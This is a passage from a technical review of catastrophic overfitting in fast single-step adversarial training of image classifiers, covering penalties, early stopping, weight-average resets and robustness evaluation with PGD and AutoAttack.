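| With momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 44.0 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 49.0 |

Either change prevents the collapse in these runs, but the penalty improves robustness more. It adds four to five points to each stored start, while replacing random noise with a stored start adds 0.7 to 2.2 points once the penalty is present. The 37.1% for FGSM-RS is misleadingly low because that run collapsed before the first learning rate drop at epoch 100, so it never reached the stage when robustness usually improves most.

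In the short training runs of Wong and colleagues, starting from an earlier perturbation worked no better than starting from uniform noise, so the benefit of reusing perturbations seems to be that it prevents catastrophic overfitting in long runs.

The penalty increased training time from 51 minutes, whichever start was used, to 73 minutes, compared with 265 for PGD training. It also lowered clean accuracy from about 86% to between 81% and 84%. FGSM-MEP reached 49.00% robust accuracy, about the same as the 48.68% of PGD training. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-MEP reached 25.67% and PGD training 25.48%, and on Tiny ImageNet they reached 17.56% and 16.00%. On ImageNet at 8/255, FGSM-BP kept 14.33% accuracy under 50-step PGD, while FGSM-RS collapsed to zero.

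Jia and colleagues also offer a proof that starting the attack from a stored perturbation helps it converge faster, but the proof's assumptions do not match the algorithm, so the evidence for this method is experimental. The proof assumes that the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most ε/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 perturbation with most pixels near the limit has a length of about √d · ε, roughly 3,000 times the assumed bound.

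### LIET and FGSM-PCO

An FGSM perturbation depends on the correct label because the attack uses the gradient of the loss for that label. A network can therefore learn to predict the class from the perturbation instead of the image, and Zhao and colleagues believe this happens during catastrophic overfitting.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) calls this self-fitting and tests for it by assigning each image a random label, computing the FGSM perturbation for that label, and measuring how often the network then predicts it. The clean image holds no information about the random label, and the attack is meant to push the prediction away from it, so a high score can only come from the perturbation. The paper concludes that the perturbation carries label information, which dominates the prediction after the collapse. This is better evidence than the comparison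 of clean and FGSM accuracy that Zhao and colleagues partly rely on.

LIET, which Pan, Tang and colleagues published in 2025, is named for eliminating this label information during training. If the perturbation no longer reveals the class, the network can lower its loss on attacked images only by classifying the image itself, which is what robustness requires.

In Pan's table, LIET reaches 49.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 26.64% on CIFAR-100 and 19.88% on Tiny ImageNet. These are strong scores, but they are weak evidence that the label information was the cause, because FGSM-PGI does not target the label and is less than half a point behind on all three datasets.

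FGSM-PCO (Wang et al., 2024) treats the attack and the weight update as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation depends on the solution of the other. It scored 48.52% on CIFAR-10 but only 19.97% on CIFAR-100 and 11.24% on Tiny ImageNet.

### The coupled loss

Pan combines the two kinds of output penalty. With z_c and z_a for the clean and attacked logits of one image, Z_c and Z_a for those of the whole batch, and B for the batch size, the loss is

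$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z_c,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c-Z_a\|_*+m\,\|z_c-z_a\|_2^2$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The weights γ and m rise linearly during training. The attack uses the same initialization and steps as GAT, but its loss also includes the nuclear norm on every other batch.

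In the two-image example, the nuclear norm is smaller for a concentrated change than for a scattered one with the same sum of squares. This is the reverse of Pan's description, which says the norm penalises changes that concentrate in a few directions. Combining the two terms still makes sense, because the squared term keeps each image's outputs close together and the nuclear norm penalises whatever scattered changes remain across the batch.

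Both penalties need the clean logits, so each batch takes three forward passes. Pan argues for comparing with the clean image, because comparing with the attack's starting point, as FGSM-PGI does, would reward the network for flattening the gradient that the attack uses. Pan reports that this destroys robustness, but the evidence is mixed at best. In the same paper, a single run that compared with the starting point reached 49.85% under AutoAttack, and FGSM-PGI itself reaches 49.89% in the paper's table.

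On CIFAR-10, with maximum weights of γ = 4.0 and m = 2.5, the coupled loss gives strong but unstable results. Two of four runs scored about 50.7%, and the other two collapsed to about 7.5%. Resetting the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops raised the four-run mean to 50.45%.

The same nuclear-norm weight ruins training on harder data. Pan varied it on CIFAR-100:

| Nuclear-norm weight γ | AutoAttack accuracy | Runs |
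|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 1 |
| 1.0 (m = 2.5) | 26.1% | 4 |
| 1.0 (m = 4.5) | 26.6% | 4 |
| 1.25 (m = 4.5) | 27.15% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 27.1% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 25.5% | 1 |
| 4.0 | 11.2% | 1 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a weight of 4.0 gave 7.8% and a weight of 1.0 gave 20.5%. Pan calls the response on CIFAR-100 an inverted U. The drop at 4.0 is large enough to make the upper side clear even with one run per setting, but the lower side is unclear because the run at 0.5 scored below those with no nuclear norm. The table also shows that the term adds little. Without it the network reaches 25.7%. A badly chosen weight lowers that by more than fourteen points, while a well-chosen one raises it by about a point and a half at most, part of which comes from the larger m.

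### Why NuAT fails on CIFAR-100

NuAT scores 50.10% on CIFAR-10 in Pan's table, among the best of the fast methods, but 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny ImageNet. The sweep suggests that the cause is a weight chosen for CIFAR-10. *SORA* also reports, from separate experiments, that a weight of 4 suits datasets with about ten classes but training collapses with more classes, so its comparison uses a weight of 1. NuAT's designers had already lowered the weight from 4.5 on CIFAR-10 to 1.5 on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where their method did well.

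Measurements by Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-100 suggest that the failure is gradient masking, in which the penalty is small because the training attack has become weak. Their NuAT network's accuracy kept falling as the attack got stronger, from 27.5% under PGD-10 to 20.2% under PGD-50 and 11.3% under AutoAttack. Under the same attacks, a PGD-trained network went from 29.6% to 28.9% and 25.5%. If the penalty had only smoothed the network too much, it would have lowered clean accuracy, but clean accuracy was higher for NuAT, at 59.7% against 57.5%.

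Part of the reason for the lower weight may be arithmetic. Suppose the attack changes each image's logits by a length r. For a batch of M images and N classes, with K the smaller of the two numbers, the nuclear norm lies between

$$r\sqrt{M}\quad\text{and}\quad r\sqrt{MK}$$

For the same change per image, the nuclear norm is smallest when all images change in the same direction and largest when the changes spread evenly over K directions. In a batch of 128, K is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100, so the maximum is √10, or 3.2, times as large for CIFAR-100. Pan's best weight fell by the same factor, from 4.0 to 1.25, but the match is probably luck, because real changes do not spread evenly. The number of classes also does not fully explain the choice of weight, since NuAT used a weight of 1 for handwritten digits, which have ten classes.

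The squared distance in GAT has no such dependence on K, and GAT's designers raised its starting weight from 10 to 20 for 100 classes. Yet GAT also does badly on the harder datasets, with 22.06% on CIFAR-100 and 11.33% on Tiny ImageNet in Pan's table, which an oversized nuclear-norm weight can't explain. Such a weight better explains why NuAT trails GAT by more than seven points on CIFAR-100 than why both methods do about equally badly on Tiny ImageNet.

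Pan's sweep tested the coupled loss, not NuAT itself, so a direct check would be to train NuAT on CIFAR-100 with weights between 1 and 1.5. For a new dataset with many classes, it is safer to start with the squared term alone, then add the nuclear norm at a weight of about 1. It is also safer to check the result with AutoAttack, because under PGD-10 NuAT appeared only two points behind PGD training.

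## Watching the run, stopping early and resetting the weights

Most of the remedies covered so far failed at some setting, such as a larger perturbation budget, a longer schedule or a different dataset, so anyone who trains with them still needs a way to notice a collapse and limit the damage. The simplest is to test the network regularly with a multi-step attack and stop training when its accuracy drops. Other methods try to save the rest of the run by switching temporarily to a stronger attack or by changing the weights directly.

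### Early stopping

Wong and colleagues check for the collapse at the end of an epoch. They attack one training batch of 128 images with five PGD steps from a single start, and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. Training images are suitable because PGD accuracy falls to zero on them too. The check comes after the damage, so the script has to keep the weights from the previous epoch:

```
Early stopping
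1  train:   run one epoch of single-step training
2  test:    p = accuracy under 5-step PGD on one training batch
3  decide:  if p is far below its value in the previous epoch:
                stop, and return the weights saved in that epoch
            otherwise:  save the weights and continue
```

They give no number for the drop. Each check uses only 128 images, so the measured accuracy varies by chance. At 40% accuracy, the difference between two checks on different batches has a standard deviation of about 6 points. A threshold of 20 points would therefore rarely stop a healthy run, and would still catch a fall from 40% to zero.

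The check needs 640 gradient calculations on single images, which adds less than 1% to the roughly 100,000 in one epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. A ten-step attack would add just over 1% and is safer, because accuracy under a three-step attack rose during the collapse in Pan's run.

With early stopping, plain FGSM training at 8/255 ended with 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 0.00% under PGD-50-10 without early stopping. FGSM-RS with an oversized step of 16/255 ended with 70.93% and 40.38%. FGSM-RS with the recommended step did not collapse and reached 83.81% and 46.06%, well above both early-stopped results.

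The learning rate schedule probably explains much of this gap. The rate peaks halfway through the 30 epochs, and judging by the training times, the plain FGSM runs stopped after about 19 epochs, when the rate was still roughly three quarters of its peak. They missed the later epochs, in which smaller updates usually improve both accuracies. Continuing from the saved weights does not solve this, because the attack and the loss that led to the collapse have not changed.

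Longer schedules have the same problem. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, trained FGSM-RS networks with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule that cuts the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75. They stopped each run when it collapsed, and none got past epoch 70. Runs that collapsed before the first cut were less robust than networks from the 30-epoch schedule, but those that survived it were more robust, so training for longer could improve robustness if the run didn't collapse too early.

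### Switching to PGD and back

Li and colleagues examined collapse more closely by testing two 30-epoch FGSM-RS runs every ten batches during the last five epochs. One had collapsed at about epoch 26. The other looked stable when tested once per epoch, but the more frequent tests showed that its robust accuracy had also dropped suddenly and then recovered within a few batches.

They conclude that the random start does not prevent the collapse but helps the network recover from it. With fresh noise, some attacks still move in a useful direction, and training on them reverses the collapse. The longer run of Kim and colleagues also recovered, after more than twenty epochs. But two runs are little evidence for a general explanation, and the random start also made collapses rarer in their later experiments, so it seems to help with both prevention and recovery.

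If recovery is what matters, a stronger attack should bring it about more reliably than noise:

```
FGSM-RS training with PGD on demand (checked every 20 batches)
1  test:    p = accuracy under PGD on a random validation batch
2  choose:  if p is more than 10 points below the previous value:
                train the next 20 batches with 10-step PGD
            otherwise:
                train the next 20 batches with FGSM-RS
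```

Li and colleagues first tried this with plain FGSM, without a random start. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and kept its robustness. The published method adds a random start because it makes collapses less frequent, so fewer batches need PGD. A network taken immediately after a recovery had 39.41% accuracy under PGD-50-10 and 38.68% under FAB, so its robustness was not limited to the ten-step attack.

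The next table gives their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs | 83.4% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM-RS with PGD on demand | 83.5% | 48.4% | 28 |
| The same as a warm-up, then PGD | 83.2% | 53.1% | 41 |
| PGD | 83.4% | 51.7% | 166 |

Switching to PGD on demand lets the run reach the later, lower learning rates, which adds 2.3 points. The run in the third row uses the method at a budget of 4/255 for the first 70 epochs, then PGD at 8/255 until it stops at epoch 78. It produces a more robust model than full PGD training does and takes a quarter of the time. Part of that gain in robustness comes from the smaller initial budget, which also raised the result of full PGD training to 52.1%.

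The rule has two weaknesses. It compares each reading only with the one before, so it can miss a gradual decline. In Pan's run, robust accuracy fell by 33 points over about 75 batches, an average of just under 9 points per 20 batches, which is below the rule's 10-point threshold. A real fall is unlikely to be so even, but the margin is small. The rule also returns to FGSM-RS after 20 batches of PGD, even if the network hasn't recovered, unless accuracy has dropped by another 10 points. Comparing each reading with the best one so far would fix both weaknesses.

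Checking every 20 batches also adds about a quarter to the compute, measured in forward-backward pairs, since a ten-step attack on one batch takes ten pairs and 20 batches of FGSM-RS training take 40. Li and colleagues, however, describe the compute per epoch as unchanged. On CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy is lower, they reduced the threshold to 5 points. At that threshold, with batches of 128 images, random variation alone would trigger PGD in nearly one in five checks.

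### Signals that change before accuracy does

A drop in PGD accuracy shows that the collapse has begun. An earlier signal would leave time to shorten the attack step or strengthen a penalty while the network is still robust.

The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a poor early warning of collapse. The two separate completely in a collapse, but Pan also found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs, so a low threshold would give false alarms and a high one would be crossed only once the collapse was under way. Statistics computed once per epoch did no better. Changes in the variance of the accuracy curves, or in the correlation between successive values, preceded only 3 of 11 collapses.

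Measures of gradient direction react sooner, but gradient alignment takes extra forward and backward passes. PertAlign, the cheaper measure from *SORA*, compares the gradients at the start and the end of the attack step:

$$\text{PertAlign}=\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y),\;\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta+\delta,y)\big)$$

where η is the random start and δ the attack step. The attack already computes the first gradient, and the weight update supplies the second at almost no extra cost.

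In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradient is (0.4, 0.01) at the original image and (−0.4, 0.01) after the full FGSM step. PertAlign is therefore almost exactly −1, which shows that the step has passed the peak. Gradient alignment would show this less clearly, because the slope along the first pixel changes sign only when the random noise raises that pixel by more than 4, which happens in a quarter of draws from the budget.

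PertAlign measures curvature along the attack step, the direction that matters for training, instead of along random noise. Like gradient alignment, it does not detect curvature that changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

In the FGSM run that *SORA* tracked batch by batch, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall near batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated. Three other measures changed later: the share of abnormal adversarial examples, ELLE's interpolation error, and the divergence between clean and attacked outputs that TRADES penalises. Since PertAlign gave no earlier warning than gradient alignment in this run, its advantage is that it takes less computation.

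The 50 batches of warning are about an eighth of an epoch, so a script has to record PertAlign at nearly every batch and average it over a short window. It also has to compare each value with earlier ones from the same run, because a fixed threshold may not transfer between datasets. PertAlign was lower on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10 even under SORA, which did not collapse on either.

A single-step method can get PertAlign without extra computation only if its weight update uses the ordinary loss on the attacked image, although *SORA* presents this as possible for any single-step method. In GAT, the attacked image enters the update only through the distance penalty, so computing PertAlign would take another backward pass.

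Pan used a more direct measure, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. In three plain FGSM runs, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. This is a much longer warning than in the *SORA* run, but the papers used different measures and training schedules, and a single run is not enough to tell which figure is typical.

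The cosine also fluctuated more as the collapse approached. Over the last 3,000 batches, its variance rose by a factor of 150 to 280 in the two runs that Pan analysed this way. Part of the increase may come from the cosine's decline, because a falling series has a larger variance than a steady one.

| Signal | Extra computation | Behaviour before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy | A PGD attack per check | Up to 15 points in healthy runs too |
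| Gradient alignment | One or two more gradients per check | Fell about 50 batches ahead |
| PertAlign | Almost none | Fell about 50 batches ahead |
| Agreement between FGSM and PGD directions | A PGD attack per check | Declined over 200–300 batches |

Pan found that an alarm based only on the most fragile images went off no earlier than one based on the average. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images at every checkpoint and recorded when each one lost its robustness for good. About 16% of the initially robust images did so at least 100 batches before the median. They tended to be images that the healthy network had classified with a small margin over the next most likely class, and a second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a similar order.

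### Where the weights go

Pan also asked what happens to the weights during the collapse and why training does not reverse it. Every 100 batches of a plain FGSM run, he saved both the weights w and their exponential moving average w̄, which each batch updates by

$$\bar w\leftarrow0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

While the weights lost most of their robustness, the PGD-10 accuracy of the average stayed between 44% and 46%.

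He then moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights and measured the network along the way:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

On each of the 12 paths between pairs of checkpoints, the loss under the training attack stayed within 7.5% of its typical level, even though the attack was recomputed at every point. On the six paths that ended after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6.

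Pan infers from this that the network drifts rather than moving to a better solution. If the training loss is flat in some direction, its gradient along that direction is close to zero. Random errors in the updates can then move the weights that way without the gradient correcting them, even if robustness is disappearing.

The loss may be less flat than it looks. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, so with ten classes a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.44, and random guessing has 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a band of 7.5% on either side of 1.8 covers almost a third of the range between those values. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled in the epoch of the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly constant training loss. Training also did not follow the straight line, so the gradients along its actual path could have been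 larger.

Pan's explanation of why the average stays robust also has a gap. He argues that random displacements cancel out, so the mean square of their average shrinks as σ²/T over T steps, while the drift of the weights grows as σ²T. The first result requires independent displacements around a fixed point, but the second requires displacements that accumulate like a random walk. The mean square of a random walk's average grows as σ²T/3, so averaging reduces the drift only by a constant factor.

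A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind. Over the 75 batches of the collapse, it moves less than 4% of the way towards the new weights, and it takes about 1,400 batches, or more than three epochs, to get halfway.

The lag cannot fully explain the protection from averaging. Among 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark by Pan and Yao, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights in four, and did not collapse within the 100 epochs in the other seven. The average should have nearly caught up with the weights after 20 epochs, so unless those seven runs collapsed close to the end, averaging must have protected them in some other way. The protection was weaker on CIFAR-100, where the average eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could reconstruct.

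### Resetting the weights to their average

If the average is still robust when the collapse appears, training can continue from there. Pan adds this rule to the coupled loss, which penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs:

```
Reset rule (after each epoch; b starts at 0)
1  test:   p = PGD-10 accuracy of the weights w
               on 1,000 validation images
2  best:   b = the larger of b and p
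3  reset:  if b − p is more than 8 points,
           and the last reset was at least 3 epochs ago,
           and there have been fewer than 5 resets:
               replace w with the weight average
```

The rule needs the waiting period because the average usually scores below the run's earlier peak, so the gap can remain large after a reset. The limit of five stops the rule from repeatedly resetting the weights to an average that is getting worse.

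Pan treats the rule as adding no compute because his protocol already runs the validation test to select the best checkpoint. If the test isn't already being run, ten PGD steps on 1,000 images add about 10% to the compute of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The weight average also takes as much memory as a second copy of the weights.

A network with averaged weights also needs its batch-normalisation statistics recomputed before testing. The batch-normalisation layers in a ResNet store the typical mean and variance of their inputs, and the values stored for the ordinary weights do not suit the averaged ones. Without correction, the averaged network scored no better than chance, so Pan recomputed the values on 4,096 training images. After a reset, further training updates them anyway.

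The threshold of 8 points lies between two measured values. Over 600 epochs of healthy runs, validation accuracy was never more than 6.5 points below its best. In the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below. The next table gives the final AutoAttack accuracy of each CIFAR-10 run:

| Threshold | AutoAttack accuracy of each run |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 50.42%, 49.90%, 50.54% |
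| 5 points | 50.72%, 50.43%, 50.57%, 50.63% |
| 8 points | 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61%, 50.60% |
| 10 points | 7.94% |
| 12 points | 50.40%, 7.84% |

The most informative comparison is between two runs with the same seed, one with a threshold of 8 points and the other with 10, which were identical up to epoch 18. With the 8-point threshold, the rule reset the weights after the first abnormal epoch, and the run ended at 50.61%. With the 10-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, and the run ended at 7.94%.

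Pan attributes the failure to averaged weights that were already partly damaged. In one epoch, the average moves about 17% of the way towards the current weights. On the measured paths, robustness fell mainly beyond 60% of the way, but those paths came from plain FGSM training, and the coupled loss may be more sensitive.

A threshold that is too low does little harm. With a threshold of 3 points, the rule reset healthy networks two to five times per run, but accuracy barely changed. For a new dataset, where nobody has measured the normal variation, 5 points is a safer first choice than 10.

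### How much the resets contribute

Two of four runs with the coupled loss collapsed without the rule, and none collapsed with it. The resets can explain only one of the two improvements, because the rule never acted in three of the four runs, including one whose seed had collapsed without it. Pan notes that adding measurements to the script changes the sequence of random numbers, and therefore which seeds collapse. That run probably avoided collapse because it got a different sequence.

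The fourth run, which ended at 50.61%, had three resets according to the paper's text but four according to its results table.

As a control, Pan reset the weights at epoch 18 in a run with the same seed, without checking its accuracy, and the run ended at 49.99%. He concludes that the reset saves the run and that the detection test only determines when to reset. A fixed reset is not usable in practice, because it requires knowing in advance when the network will collapse.

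Another explanation is also possible. Half of the runs survive without any intervention, so any change to the run shortly before the collapse might have changed the outcome. Resetting to an earlier epoch's ordinary weights would show whether the average matters, but Pan's controls do not include this test.

The rule failed in another run, where the network collapsed five times within 31 epochs, used up all five resets and ended with an AutoAttack accuracy of about 7.5%. A continuous version, which pulls the weights gently towards the average throughout training, failed in one of five runs. When Pan made the pull two and a half times as strong, training failed in the only run he tried, because the pull also held back useful updates.

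The rule cannot fix plain FGSM training. The network ended at 38.34% under AutoAttack, about what the average reaches in the benchmark without resets. When Pan removed the waiting period and the limit, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs and accuracy was 37.99%. He attributes this to plain FGSM steadily pushing the weights in a harmful direction, so that the average follows. But his evidence that the average stays robust comes from plain FGSM runs. The two findings are compatible if the average stays robust through each collapse but training from it soon leads to another. In that case, resetting achieves little more than early stopping.

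Four runs are also too few to estimate how often the method fails. If the true failure rate were 53%, four successes in a row would still occur 5% of the time. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the rule never acted in the reported runs, so the high scores there are due to the coupled loss. Some collapses do not show up in validation accuracy, so no rule based on it can catch them.

### Retraining after a collapse and penalising outlying weights

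The damage from a collapse appears to spread over much of the network, so resetting only some of the weights may not be enough. Pan tested this by restoring parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values. Restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised validation PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Restoring a random 20% lowered it to 1.0%.

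Zhao and colleagues nevertheless look for a remedy in individual weights. They see the collapse as a kind of backdoor, so they try methods for removing backdoors. After a collapse, they train for one epoch on clean images and then return to fast adversarial training. Some versions first replace the early layers' weights with new random values.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where FGSM-RS ends at 0.00%. Retraining the whole network on clean images gave 73.79% clean accuracy and 15.11% under AutoAttack. Retraining only the early layers did not help. Zhao and colleagues write that the collapse tends to return after such treatment, although their table lists all three runs as stable for four of the five versions. The treatment repairs a collapsed network but does not remove the cause of the collapse.

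For lasting protection, they propose a penalty on outlying weights. In collapsed networks, they found weights much larger than the rest of their layer. Let m be the average absolute weight in a layer. For each weight w in the convolutional layers, the penalty adds

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{|w-m|}{m+10^{-5}}-10\Big)\,|w-m|$$

A weight of 2m contributes about 0.0001m, a weight of 11m contributes 10m, and a weight of 13m contributes almost 90m. Ordinary weights can therefore change freely, while the penalty rises quickly for extreme ones. A threshold below 10 would restrict ordinary weights too, and a higher one would allow outliers.

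With this penalty, all three runs of each method were stable at 16/255. FGSM-RS ended at 74.84% clean and 15.70% AutoAttack accuracy, and FGSM-MEP ended at 65.33% and 22.21%. In the same table, NuAT reached 75.29% and 18.06%. The penalty prevents the collapse, but the underlying method still limits how robust the network becomes.

Zhao and colleagues also compared it with two simpler ways of limiting the weights, again using three runs each. One of them, an ordinary penalty on squared weights, did not prevent the collapse late in training. It shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, regardless of how far that weight stands out from the others in its layer.

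Weight clipping, which cuts off any weight beyond the same threshold, helped only partly. Training became unstable, the collapse could return at any time, and robustness was slightly lower. The experiments don't isolate the cause, but it may be that clipping changes a weight after the update without changing the training loss, so the next gradient can push the weight straight back to the limit. Each cut also changes the network abruptly. The penalty is part of the loss, so it pushes back harder as a weight approaches the threshold.

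## Testing whether a remedy has held

Validation accuracy under PGD-10 can serve as a stopping criterion during training, but a network that has lost its robustness sometimes still scores well on it, so a finished network needs a harder test. The steps below are ordered from least to most compute, and a network that fails one needs no further testing.

| Step | Test | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
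| 1 | Clean accuracy, and FGSM at several budgets | A loss that bends along the FGSM direction |
| 2 | PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps | Robustness that fades as the attack gets longer |
| 3 | PGD-50 with ten random restarts | Robustness that depends on where the attack starts |
| 4 | AutoAttack, with the result of each part | Gradient masking that PGD does not reveal |
| 5 | The last checkpoint as well as the best | A collapse hidden by checkpoint selection |
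| 6 | Several seeds, each reported separately | A collapse that occurs in only some runs |
| 7 | Training at a larger budget and for longer | Settings close to the point of collapse |
| 8 | Other architectures and data, same settings | Settings that work only where someone tuned them |

Steps 1 to 4 test one network, which is enough for someone who only needs that network. The others test the training method.

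### FGSM and PGD

Accuracy should never rise as the perturbation budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 5/255. If it does rise, the attack has become weaker. Teymourian and colleagues used FGSM to attack a collapsed network that had been trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Its accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. Under the same attacks, the accuracy of a network trained with N-FGSM fell from 69.31% to 62.83% and then 50.26%. If FGSM starts from the clean image, the same gradient can be used for every budget, so each extra budget needs only one more forward pass.

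A PGD test needs enough steps to cover the whole perturbation budget. Pan measured 86% accuracy during a collapse using a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, which could move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting value, less than the budget of 8/255. This limit may partly explain the high accuracy, since the collapsed network in which Teymourian and colleagues found epsilon overfitting also classified most images correctly after an FGSM step of 6/255.

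Running the attack with several different step counts shows whether it has converged. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, increasing the count from 10 to 50 steps lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by at most about two points for every method except ELLE. A larger drop means even 50 steps may be too few.

Restarting the attack from several random points makes it less dependent on any one start. On a curved loss surface, one start may leave the attack stuck while another leads to an adversarial example, and taking more steps from the first start doesn't help.

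### What AutoAttack finds that PGD misses

The next table shows robust accuracy for four methods in the same benchmark, averaged over three seeds. CR (constraint relaxation) is the benchmark's second strong attack, and SSAT is the benchmark's name for Kim and colleagues' intermediate-step method.

| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | CR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, averaged weights | 55.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
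| N-FGSM | 53.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| SSAT | 52.4% | 51.7% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| ELLE | 50.7% | 48.9% | 47.2% | 39.8% | 32.5% |

SSAT passes the second step of the test because its accuracy barely changes as PGD gets longer. But its accuracy falls from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack, a drop of 13 points compared with four or five for the first two methods. Under PGD-50, SSAT is five points more robust than PGD training without averaged weights, but under AutoAttack it is six points less robust.

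The method alone does not explain this gap, which was under two points in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Pan and Yao train every network with label smoothing and averaged weights, then keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images. Any of these choices could contribute to the gap. Selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy favours those whose robustness PGD overestimates.

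AutoAttack differs from plain PGD in its step lengths, losses and gradient-free part, so its final score does not show why PGD failed. The results of its separate attacks are more informative. The standard version of AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on only the images that survived the earlier ones. If Square Attack, the gradient-free one, still breaks many of the remaining images, the other three were relying on misleading gradients.

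On a healthy network, it should find almost nothing. Pan compared the full set with a shorter version that used only the two PGD-based attacks, and his networks' scores differed by at most 0.02 points. The shorter version is therefore good enough for choosing between settings during development. The final test should still use the full set, because agreement on healthy networks doesn't show how the shorter version performs on a masked one.

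CR is within a tenth of a point of AutoAttack for the first three methods in the table, but its average for ELLE is seven points higher, so relying on CR alone can be misleading.

Pan also checked which of 500 validation images were still classified correctly under AutoAttack. Healthy networks mostly agreed on which images were hard, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order) of 0.82. One collapsed network had a correlation of only 0.39 with the others. A low correlation is a reason to investigate, but a high one is weak evidence of robustness because much of the agreement comes from images that are hard to classify even without an attack.

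### One failed run inside an average

ELLE, which penalises interpolation errors in the loss, has a standard deviation between seeds of 8.82 points under PGD-50 and 25.27 points under AutoAttack. Three similar runs could not produce a spread of 25 points. Suppose that two runs scored a and the third scored a lower value b. The mean m and the sample standard deviation s are then

$$m=\frac{2a+b}{3},\qquad s=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt3}$$

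and solving for the two scores gives

$$a=m+\frac{s}{\sqrt3},\qquad b=m-\frac{2s}{\sqrt3}$$

With m = 32.46 and s = 25.27, two runs scored about 47% under AutoAttack and the third about 3%. The same calculation for every attack gives:

| Inferred accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50 | CR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ELLE runs | 52.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| Third ELLE run | 46.7% | 42.0% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 3.3% |

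These are inferences from published averages, and anyone relying on them should first check the per-seed data that Pan and Yao have released. The pattern is plausible, though, because the two good runs look like ordinary N-FGSM networks and the third loses accuracy with every stronger attack.

The AutoAttack estimate for the failed run hardly depends on the assumption that the other two runs had similar scores. The failed run must have scored between 3% and 4% unless one of the others scored above 52%, which would be higher than the average of any method in the benchmark. The PGD-50 estimate also assumes that the same run did worst under both attacks. If a different run had the lowest PGD-50 score, the failed run's PGD-50 score would be even higher than the estimate from the table.

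The spread in clean accuracy in the published row is also exactly 8.82 points, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The PGD-50 entry is probably correct, because the inferred 37% continues the decline from 46.7% and 42.0%.

None of the three runs scored near the 32.46% average. The method more likely matches N-FGSM in most runs and sometimes fails completely, but the average alone makes it look stable with poor robustness. A tester should therefore publish every seed's score, or at least the lowest.

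### Validation scores and the choice of checkpoint

Pan's validation test never detected the failure of one network, which he trained with the coupled loss and without resetting the weights. At the end of training, its PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images was 59.2%, higher than the about 55% that healthy runs reached on the test set. On the test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack.

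Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution and that no statistic computed on validation images could have revealed the failure. The evidence does not establish this, because training never used the 1,000 validation images and the comparison changes both the images and the attack. Running PGD-50 or AutoAttack on the validation images would show which change matters, but Pan does not report that test.

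Clean accuracy might have revealed the failure too. The network classified 92.6% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 79% to 81% for Pan's healthy runs. *SORA* reports a similar figure, 92.99%, for a ResNet-18 trained without attacks. Clean accuracy near that level is suspicious in an adversarially trained network.

A second collapsed network in Pan's experiments had 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Comparing FGSM with PGD would have revealed this collapse, because the network's FGSM accuracy was 74.0% and the cosine between the two attack directions was only 0.055. But in the network with 59.2% validation accuracy, this cosine was 0.854, so agreement between FGSM and PGD does not guarantee robustness.

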